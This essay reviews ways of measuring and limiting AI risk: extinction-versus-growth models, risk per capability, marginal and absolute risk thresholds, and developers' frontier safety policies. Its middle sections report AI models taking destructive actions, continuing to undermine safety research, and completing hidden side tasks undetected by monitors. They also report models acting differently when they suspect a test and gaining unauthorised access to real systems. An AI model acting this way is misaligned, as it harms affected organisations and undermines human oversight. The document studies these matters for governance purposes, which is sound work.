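chance of survival = e<sup>−0.01T</sup>

Society chooses T to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by u(c), the wellbeing that people get from consumption c, where death counts as zero. Another year of AI is worthwhile if the gain in wellbeing is larger than the expected loss:

0.10 × c × u′(c) > 0.01 × u(c)

Here u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Rearranging gives:

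u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < 10

The left side is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Since 6 is less than 10, society should start using the technology. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with further consumption, and society should stop using it when the value reaches 10.

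How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists measure it with a parameter, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
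|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A modest disagreement about how much money is worth to rich people therefore changes the acceptable risk of extinction from one in three to one in fifty. With γ at 2, wellbeing also can't rise more than a sixth above today's level, so even unlimited consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the threshold drops from 10 to 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society shouldn't start at all, whatever γ is.

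Jones's rule is itself a limit on a ratio. The risk per unit of growth is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, and it must stay below one divided by the value of a year of life, which is one-sixth today and falls to one-tenth as people get richer. A limit fixed at one-sixth would never require society to stop, even though the chance of extinction would reach 63 per cent after 100 years. The model therefore supports taking benefits into account, but it counts against a limit that stays the same as wealth grows.

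The simple model assumes, among other things, that society can't make the technology safer before using it and that everyone shares equally in the gains. Jones also considers a version in which AI lengthens people's lives. People then accept much higher risks, because they stand to gain years of life as well as lose them. The answer depends on the yearly chance of extinction as much as on γ, and nobody has measured that chance.

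### Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin and on nearly every measure available to it. It also believed the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released".

The company explained this with a comparison to mountaineering guides. Experienced guides are more careful than novices but may put their clients in more danger, because their skill gets them hired for harder climbs and lets them take clients to more remote places.

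Anthropic gives three reasons why the same applies to AI. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Its solutions also tend to be harder for users to follow, so they are less likely to notice a mistake. And because it usually works well, people give it more freedom and check it less often. In the harm identity, severity and exposure rise while the tendency to misbehave falls.

That tendency fell sharply. One of Anthropic's tests placed models partway through a difficult task on a simulated company's systems, with little time and no human to ask. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3 per cent of cases and was ineffective, for instance by giving up too easily, in another 0.5 per cent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card, gives overall failure rates of 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview.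 Deceptive behaviour and cooperation with attempted misuse both fell by more than half from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Rates in real use were even lower. Anthropic automatically monitored its own staff's use of the model and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. It found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000, and only in earlier versions of the model.

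Even so, Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. It attributes the increase in incidents mainly to wider use of the model and partly to slightly worse behaviour in those versions.

Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often per task as the old one, but people give it four times as many tasks and each failure does three times as much damage. Total harm rises by 20 per cent (0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2). If the new model also scores 30 per cent higher on a capability index, harm per point falls by about 8 per cent, and the developer has met a target of reducing risk per unit of capability.

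Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It adds that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be riskier still, so safety measures have to improve faster as capability grows. Anthropic doesn't put a number on the risk, so nobody can calculate Mythos Preview's risk per unit of capability. But the model was also far more capable than its predecessors, and the ratio would have fallen on any scale where capability grew proportionally more than risk.

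Despite the model's improved alignment, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, where it judged that the benefits justified the risks. It restricted access mainly because of the model's skill at hacking, though its policy didn't require it to do so.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was so well aligned has gaps. An outside tester gave models a record in which they seemed to have already begun undermining safety research. A later test version of Mythos Preview continued undermining it in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's 24-hour safety review, held before its staff could use the model widely, also missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later use. A capable model can do the most damage in long sessions on real networks, which are hard to imitate in a test.

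Another weakness of the guide comparison is that climbers choose a harder route to reach the summit and accept the danger themselves. If a model damages a hospital's computers, the patients will have had no say in how much freedom it got. A low ratio of risk to capability may be acceptable to a customer who gets the benefits, but it gives those patients no reason to accept the harm.

### What happened with later models

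Caution didn't always improve with capability in Anthropic's later models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar alignment profile to Mythos Preview and took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was more capable than Mythos Preview but slightly less well aligned in Anthropic's tests, and it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

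The smaller Sonnet models followed the same pattern as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models, even though other Claude models were already more capable.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic kept the higher rating and explained that it reflected greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The estimate rose because Anthropic had learned more about its existing models, so the estimated risk per unit of capability would also have risen, even though no model had changed. In November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the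 documentation for the next version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and tentatively agreed that the risk "remains 'low'".

The incidents also show how hard it is to quantify risk, the numerator of the ratio. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which puts the rate at one in 120 million.

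The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a very different figure. It ran Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times, deliberately giving it internet access and turning off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

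These rates describe different settings, so a developer would need to know how often each setting occurs in real use to combine them into an estimate of total harm. Extrapolating to the next model is even harder because a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, as Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A ratio of risk to capability makes sense only if the risk measure isn't just another measure of capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety tests of the time had this flaw. Across dozens of models, scores on many of these tests correlated strongly with both general ability and training compute. A model can do better on a test of truthfulness, for example, simply because it knows more facts.

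A developer could therefore present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Dividing such a score by a capability index would be dividing capability by itself. The study proposed that safety research pursue goals that researchers can separate from general capability and measure independently.

Those results come from models now more than two years old. Anthropic's newer tests, which measure models' behavior more than their knowledge, have had mixed results. Some risks have continued to fall as models improve. Mythos 5 achieved the best score yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

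Other risks have grown with capability. Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task without a monitor detecting it in about 3.8 per cent of attempts in which it reasoned at length, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. In a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, an early version of Mythos Preview was much more aggressive towards competitors than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were.

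More capable models may also be better at recognising tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined models' internal workings for signs that they treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. It found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. If models behave better when they suspect a test, measured risk could fall as capability rises even if their behaviour in real use stayed the same.

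## Marginal risk: how much one more system adds

A developer deciding whether to release a model controls only part of the danger from AI. Criminals will attack computers whether or not the model comes out, and rivals will keep selling their own models. The part that depends on the decision is marginal risk, which is the difference between the expected harm if the model is released and the expected harm if it isn't (the baseline).

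Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack next year is 2 per cent if a company holds back its new model and 2.5 per cent if it releases the model. The marginal risk of release is half a percentage point, and the absolute risk after release is 2.5 per cent. Both figures measure risk over the whole year rather than per use, so the company can't lower either one by attracting millions of harmless users.

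### Choosing a baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines. A developer can compare its model with human performance on the same task, the world at some earlier date, its own previous model, or a competitor's model.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model seems to add risk or remove it. Suppose a new chatbot answers ten million medical questions a week and gives dangerous advice in 200 of those answers. The table compares it with four other ways of answering the same questions.

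| Baseline | Dangerous answers a week in the baseline | Marginal risk of the new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100 | 100 more |
| Search engines, before modern AI | 150 | 50 more |
| The developer's previous model | 400 | 200 fewer |
| A rival's model | 250 | 50 fewer |

Each comparison has a weakness. Comparing the system with doctors assumes that doctors would otherwise have answered the questions, but nobody was going to pay them to answer ten million more a week. Improving on the previous model shows progress, but the previous model may have been unacceptable. A rival's model is relevant only if people would have used it instead.

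For severe risks, developers often measure the risk a model adds against a baseline from a fixed date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, sets one of its thresholds by how much a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used a 2023 baseline to assess its models before adding safeguards, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies.

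*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems. A post-AI baseline includes the models already available, even the most dangerous. Suppose the expected damage from some crime is $100 million a year without modern AI, $140 million with the models already available, and $145 million once a new model is released. The new model's marginal risk is then $45 million a year by the pre-AI baseline and $5 million by the post-AI one. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they referred to.

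### Why developers use marginal risk

Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. Nobody knows how many people will try to make a biological weapon next year, but researchers can give novices a harmless laboratory task and compare those who have a model's help with those who don't. If 30 per cent succeed with the model and 20 per cent without it, the model raises the success rate by half, however many people try.

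That advantage is smaller than it looks, because the experiment measures only a proportional increase. A developer that wants to limit extra deaths still needs an estimate of the number of attempts.

Marginal risk also shows what a decision would change. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a company adds little safety by guarding its own against theft. Williams and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies reason this way about security when they compare their models with ones whose weights are public. The argument for the marginal approach is strong here because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

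Competition gives companies another reason to favor a marginal-risk standard. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a standard fixed at, say, 2023 levels of risk could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals keep weaker safeguards. A fixed standard also doesn't adjust for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Permission to match a rival

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frontier safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these policies explicitly or implicitly compared the company's models with those of its competitors.

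| Company | What its policy provided in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might accept weaker security for a model no more capable than public models "that have weaker security" |
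| Meta | A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
| Microsoft | It considered "the marginal capability uplift" over existing tools, including models with public weights |
| Amazon | It asked whether a model gave "material 'uplift'" beyond public research and existing tools |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons. Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk in such a case, and promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Its original 2023 policy had allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the authorities.

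The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets stricter conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a model and judge that weakening its own safeguards wouldn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence that they are. The clause still drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025).

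### What a company would have to know

To use a clause like this responsibly, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them wouldn't meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three are hard to establish, and found no explanation in the policies of how companies would do so.

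Developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. Anthropic would know less about a competitor's model, and might have to rely on published results that came from different testing methods or exaggerated performance.

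Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret. OpenAI's internal safety advisers consider "public evidence" of the protections on other companies' models. An adviser who overestimates a rival's capabilities, or misses some of its safeguards, will conclude that OpenAI can relax its own. Competitive pressure encourages both mistakes. Companies could make fewer of them by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

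Whether total risk would stay the same depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say it would stay the same only if attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. If a terrorist has heard only of the most famous chatbot, weakening its safeguards could help him even though a lesser-known model would already have answered.

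The number of accidents depends on how many people use the weaker system. Suppose a small company with 10 million users drops its safeguards and causes one serious harm per million users a week, or 10 harms. A larger company with 900 million users causes 0.2 per million, or 180 harms. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards until it causes 0.9 per million, it is still safer per user than its rival, but its weekly total rises to 810. Together, the two companies would then cause 820 harms a week instead of 190.

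OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out such a change, but a promise only to stay safer than the rival would allow it. The clause covers only the severe dangers that OpenAI formally tracks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the brief's examples of bad health advice and worsening mental illness are stronger objections to the general argument than to this clause.

The objection does apply to loss of control, which is a severe danger. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding a second, independent model with the same chance nearly doubles the risk that at least one escapes, to 1.99 per cent. Escaped models might also help each other, by design or by accident.

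### How the clauses have changed

OpenAI's clause was apparently still in force in 2026. In its governance framework that May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It had expected to revise the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company was still applying the framework in August, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical capability.

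Google DeepMind had softened its position before the GovAI brief appeared, saying in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, drops this sentence but keeps comparisons with rivals. The company reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

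The April update of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps that reasoning for misuse and extends it to a new, lower tier of "significant" rather than severe harm. The company therefore uses two baselines for the same model, defining the dangerous level of capability by comparison with a world without generative AI but allowing itself to consider rivals' models when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. As in the 2025 version, the listed considerations for releasing models that could automate AI research don't include rivals' safeguards. That fits GovAI's view that the argument is weakest for risks involving autonomy, although Google DeepMind may still compare its security with that of similar models.

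Meta made the largest change. Under its 2025 wording, a model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two models could each enable an attack, neither would have qualified. Under the second version of the policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. A model can meet this test even if another could enable the same attack. Meta still compares each new model with similar ones to anticipate its risks. It had updated the policy by April 2026, when it released its Muse Spark model, according to Fortune (2026).

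Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the comparison with existing tools and public models almost unchanged. Anthropic replaced its clause with new rules in 2026.

### Thirty small increases

A post-AI baseline moves each time someone releases a model. Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 2 per cent to existing risk, and thirty releases each use the full allowance:

1.02³⁰ ≈ 1.81

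Risk has risen by 81 per cent, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. Ten developers each releasing three models a year would produce that increase in one year.

The increase is more than 60 per cent (30 × 2) because the allowance grows with the risk. If the harm starts at $500 billion a year, roughly the estimate for cybercrime used earlier, the first release is allowed to add $10 billion. The thirtieth is allowed to add almost $18 billion, bringing the total to about $906 billion.

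A fixed baseline prevents this drift. If risk had to stay within 25 per cent of its starting level, eleven releases would pass and the twelfth would fail, because twelve increases of 2 per cent compound to about 27 per cent. The developer of the twelfth model might reasonably complain that its model was no worse than the first, and someone would have to decide how to share the remaining allowance.

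Alaga and Chen warn that when developers use post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes too high. The Frontier Model Forum calls the same process "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

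Williams and colleagues distinguish this slow accumulation from a sudden race to the bottom, in which several companies weaken their safeguards at once because one rival has done so. Both seem possible without a regulator. The slow version may be harder to stop, because no single release gives the public or the government an obvious reason to step in.

### Smaller steps at the same pace

The machine learning researcher David Krueger objects to marginal risk as a standard for AI policy. He compares AI developers with a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless wouldn't make that risk acceptable. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, and a second raises the total to 21 per cent, adding almost as much risk as the first.

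Krueger also argues that the approach discourages cooperation. In his view, developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and a rule that takes everyone else's recklessness as given makes the failure to agree seem normal. One reply was that people who work on advanced AI believe their contribution improves the odds of a good outcome, and don't usually defend their work by saying that it adds little risk. Krueger answered that he was criticising the adoption of marginal risk as an official standard, not individuals' reasons for their work.

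His most practical objection is that a developer can pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps. Under a limit of 2 per cent per release, a model that raises risk by 12 per cent fails. If the company reaches the same level of risk through six releases that each add 1.9 per cent, every release passes. Risk rises just as fast if the six releases take no longer than the single one would have.

Google DeepMind has a partial safeguard against this. It decides whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment by comparing it with the last version that had one, so small improvements add up until they trigger another assessment. But this only determines when the company runs an assessment, and during the assessment it can still compare the model with whatever rivals have released in the meantime.

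A limit on the increase in risk per year would remove the advantage of splitting a release into parts, though Krueger says he hasn't seen anyone propose one. Total risk would still depend on the number of companies. If ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, total risk rises by about 10 per cent that month.

### When risks overlap

Krueger also calculated roughly that each leading developer should account for between a tenth and a third of the total risk, since there are between three and ten of them, depending on how one counts. If the total risk is a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much.

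A commenter replied that this overestimates what one developer adds, and gave a deliberately simple example. Each of several developers has an independent 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whoever succeeds first determines what happens, and has only a 10 per cent chance of having made the system safe. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

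| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds 2.9 percentage points, rather than the 30 or so given by dividing the total by three. Krueger accepted the correction. His rough method works better when risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97 per cent and the third developer adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third of the total.

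The correction is sound, but it gives another reason to distrust marginal targets. The three developers in the table are identical, and each adds only 2.9 points to the risk from the other two, so a limit of 3 points per developer would let all three continue. Yet the chance of catastrophe is 89.3 per cent, far more than the 8.6 points their marginal risks add up to.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems hold all the owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they caused together.

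Correlated risks make marginal estimates smaller still. As Krueger acknowledges, AI developers use similar technology, so if one company's system is uncontrollable, the others' may be too. Suppose the shared technology has a 1 per cent chance of being catastrophically unsafe, and one developer using it would be enough to cause a disaster. The risk is then 1 per cent whether there is one developer or ten, so if there are ten, removing any one of them would not reduce it.

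Competition can increase marginal risk. A new developer may cause its rivals to hurry and take more risks, which adds to total risk even if its own model is harmless. An estimate that treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed leaves this out.

### At least as safe as the existing system

European transport regulation has a marginal rule that avoids some of these problems. The rule, known by its French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), forbids new systems from being more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline gets stricter as technology improves, so if a new railway design halves the risk of a collision, later designs have to match it.

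Comparing a new AI model with the most dangerous one on the market lets a careless release loosen the standard for everyone else. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Transport systems also often replace older ones. If a railway replaces a signalling system that has two expected deaths a year with an equally safe one, the total stays at two. If a second line with the same risk opens beside the first, the total rises to four, unless its passengers would otherwise have travelled more dangerously. New AI models take over some work from older ones, but they also attract new users and new kinds of task, and older models with public weights remain available.

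The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards to allow the comparison. Such a promise would resemble the transport rule and could stop companies from following their least careful competitor. But European regulators apply their rule to railways that the public already accepts as safe, and nobody has shown that today's AI models meet that standard.

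## Absolute limits on risk

Several small increases in risk can each pass a marginal test and still add up to a danger nobody would have accepted at the start. An absolute limit prevents this because it applies to the total risk. For example, a government could require that the annual chance of AI systems killing more than 1,000 people in one event stay below 1 in 10,000.

### What a limit has to specify

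A limit on harm needs a rule for deciding which harms a model has caused. Koessler and colleagues start with the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. On its own, this test would cover a vast number of remote effects, so they suggest that a limit might include only direct harm. Injuries to users and attacks by criminals would count, but the hardship of workers who lost their jobs to AI would not.

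The limit must also cover a set period of time. Twelve months would fit companies' yearly planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years. If a model helped terrorists start such a project this year, the attack might happen after the twelve months had ended and not count toward the limit.

US nuclear regulators set one goal for individuals within a mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles. Harm from a general-purpose model is not limited to one area, since a cyberattack can hit any computer on the internet. Koessler and colleagues therefore think a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world.

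The choice with the largest effect on the total is whose risk the limit covers. Suppose each model has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With n models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 100 models, this is about 9.5 per cent. The table shows what a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year permits if ten companies have ten models each and use their full allowance.

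| The limit applies to | Permitted risk per model | Chance of a catastrophe across the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Each company | About 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| The whole industry | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

These totals assume that the models fail independently. If all 100 had the same flaw and could only fail together, the chance of a catastrophe would be 0.1 per cent, the same as for one model, though the catastrophe would probably be worse. Either way, the total can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is 10 per cent for 100 models. A regulator can therefore stay within its limit by dividing it among the models, even without knowing how closely their failures are related, as long as each model's estimate includes disasters that it would cause jointly with others.

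### Limits for accidents of different sizes

Regulators who want to be stricter about one large accident than about many small ones use a frequency-fatality curve, or F/N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis shows F, the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line, and a plant passes if its whole curve lies below it. The line usually has this form:

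F = C / Nᵃ

C sets how strict the limit is overall, and a sets how much rarer larger accidents must be. If a is 1, accidents that kill at least 1,000 people must be ten times as rare as those that kill at least 100. If a is 2, they must be a hundred times as rare.

Regulators set very different limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that compared limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. The British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The Swiss are not necessarily more cautious, because the two sets of limits may cover very different amounts of activity.

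In the 1990s the Dutch engineer Han Vrijling and colleagues worked out how to derive the line for one installation from a limit for the whole country. They limited the average number of deaths a year plus a margin for bad years:

average + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 100 × β

The figure of 100 is scaled to the Netherlands. The policy factor β ranges from 0.01, for dangers imposed on people who get nothing in return, to 100, for dangers people freely choose.

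Now suppose the country has m independent installations, each with a small yearly chance p of an accident that kills N people. The average number of deaths is m × p × N, and the standard deviation is about N × √(m × p). For rare accidents the average is much smaller than the standard deviation, so it can be left out:

3 × N × √(m × p) ≤ 100 × β

p ≤ (100 × β / 3)² / (m × N²)

With β at 0.03 and 1,000 installations, the limit for each installation is 0.001 / N². The yearly chance of an accident with 10 deaths may be at most 1 in 100,000, and that of an accident with 1,000 deaths at most 1 in a billion. The Dutch government used this limit for hazardous industrial sites.

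Because m is in the denominator, each installation's share shrinks as the number of installations grows. If the country builds another 1,000 plants, the permitted chance of an accident at each plant halves, including at the old ones. A limit per reactor-year or per flight-hour doesn't tighten as reactors or flights are added. In practice, the Dutch authorities treated the line as a guideline and kept it at 0.001 / N² instead of tightening it for every new plant.

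The method would be harder to use for AI because it assumes that installations fail independently, and copies of similar models may not. If all 1,000 installations could only fail together, the standard deviation would be proportional to m instead of √m, and the permitted chance of failure for each would be 1,000 times smaller again.

The line also gives absurd results for very large disasters. For a million deaths, 0.001 / N² is one in a quadrillion a year, and no developer could produce evidence for that. Engineers designed these curves for accidents that kill perhaps thousands of people. For AI, a single limit on the chance of any disaster above a certain size seems more practical.

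A regulator would also have to decide what counts as an installation. If every model got an equal share, a company could get ten shares by releasing ten small variants. Models with public weights raise the same problem, because anyone can modify them and publish the result.

### Koessler and colleagues on risk thresholds

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries have chosen acceptable levels of risk in three main ways: by looking at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, by copying other industries' limits, or by weighing costs against benefits. Copying seems to be the most common, which may explain why many regulators set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year.

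Few regulators have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis, but maritime regulators have. They estimated how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would work badly for AI, because companies' revenue doesn't include much of the value of scientific discoveries.

Despite these difficulties, Koessler and colleagues think a stated level of acceptable risk has several advantages. It concerns the harm that society cares about, while capability and computing power are only proxies for that harm. It lets a company compare cyberattacks with biological weapons in deaths or dollars and spend its safety budget accordingly. It makes it harder for a company to decide after a risk assessment that whatever it found is acceptable. And it doesn't tie companies to particular safeguards that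 may soon be out of date.

Their main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Few incidents have happened, researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them.

A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. One remedy is to assign each step, such as obtaining a pathogen, growing it or releasing it, to a different assessor, so that no assessor can easily steer the final figure. Regulators could also check the estimates, but this would take a lot of expertise.

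Koessler and colleagues think a limit on risk must specify which harms it covers. This is their answer to the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and they accept that its developers can't foresee or answer for everything people do with it. They also acknowledge that people will disagree about how much risk is acceptable. But companies already decide this implicitly whenever they release a model, so avoiding the discussion leaves the decision to the companies.

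They advise setting a risk threshold, using it to help choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a company accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance a year that its model leads to a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths, and it expects 20 groups a year to attempt one. If the model gives each group a 1-in-200,000 chance of success, the risk is at the limit (20 / 200,000 = 1 / 10,000). The company would set its capability threshold at the level of ability that gives each group this chance.

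If a stronger model gave each group a 1-in-1,000 chance, the risk would be 2 per cent a year, and safeguards would have to stop 99.5 per cent of attempts. The company can then test for the dangerous ability and the strength of the safeguards, both of which are easier to measure than the risk itself.

The weakness of this approach is that the risk can grow even though the model passes the same tests. In the example, the risk is ten times the limit if 200 groups make the attempt instead of 20. A company that sets a capability threshold this way has to recalculate it as the numbers of attackers, users and models increase, much as aviation regulators have to revisit their accident rates when traffic grows.

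Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are still too unreliable for decisions to follow from them automatically. If an estimate exceeds the threshold, the company could instead be required to inform its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

### What European and Californian law limit

Neither the European Union nor California has set a limit on total risk from AI. California's SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but these apply to a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and its risk must be "foreseeable and material".

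Under this definition, if 100 separate incidents killed 40 people each, none would count as a catastrophe, although 4,000 people would have died. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

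Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI write their own criteria for acceptable "systemic risk" and promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet them. This is an absolute limit, but the company chooses the level, and the code doesn't set a numerical severity. The code also sets no limit on total risk. Each promise covers only the risks from that company's model, so even a strict level wouldn't limit the combined risk from the whole industry.

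In the twelve frameworks that the same study examined, no company stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity or described how it had chosen an acceptable level. xAI came fairly close to specifying a severity, with a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it didn't give a probability.

Definitions of "catastrophic" also vary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses California's definition in a separate document. An incident with 60 deaths would therefore be a catastrophe under state law but probably not under the company's main safety policy, so "low catastrophic risk" could mean quite different things in the two documents.

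### Anthropic's commitment and its replacement

Anthropic used to describe its policy in absolute terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy listed levels of capability and the protections each would require, but didn't define "acceptable" with a number. Anthropic committed to pausing if it reached a level without the required protections. The commitment was never entirely unconditional, because the policy also had a clause about less careful rivals.

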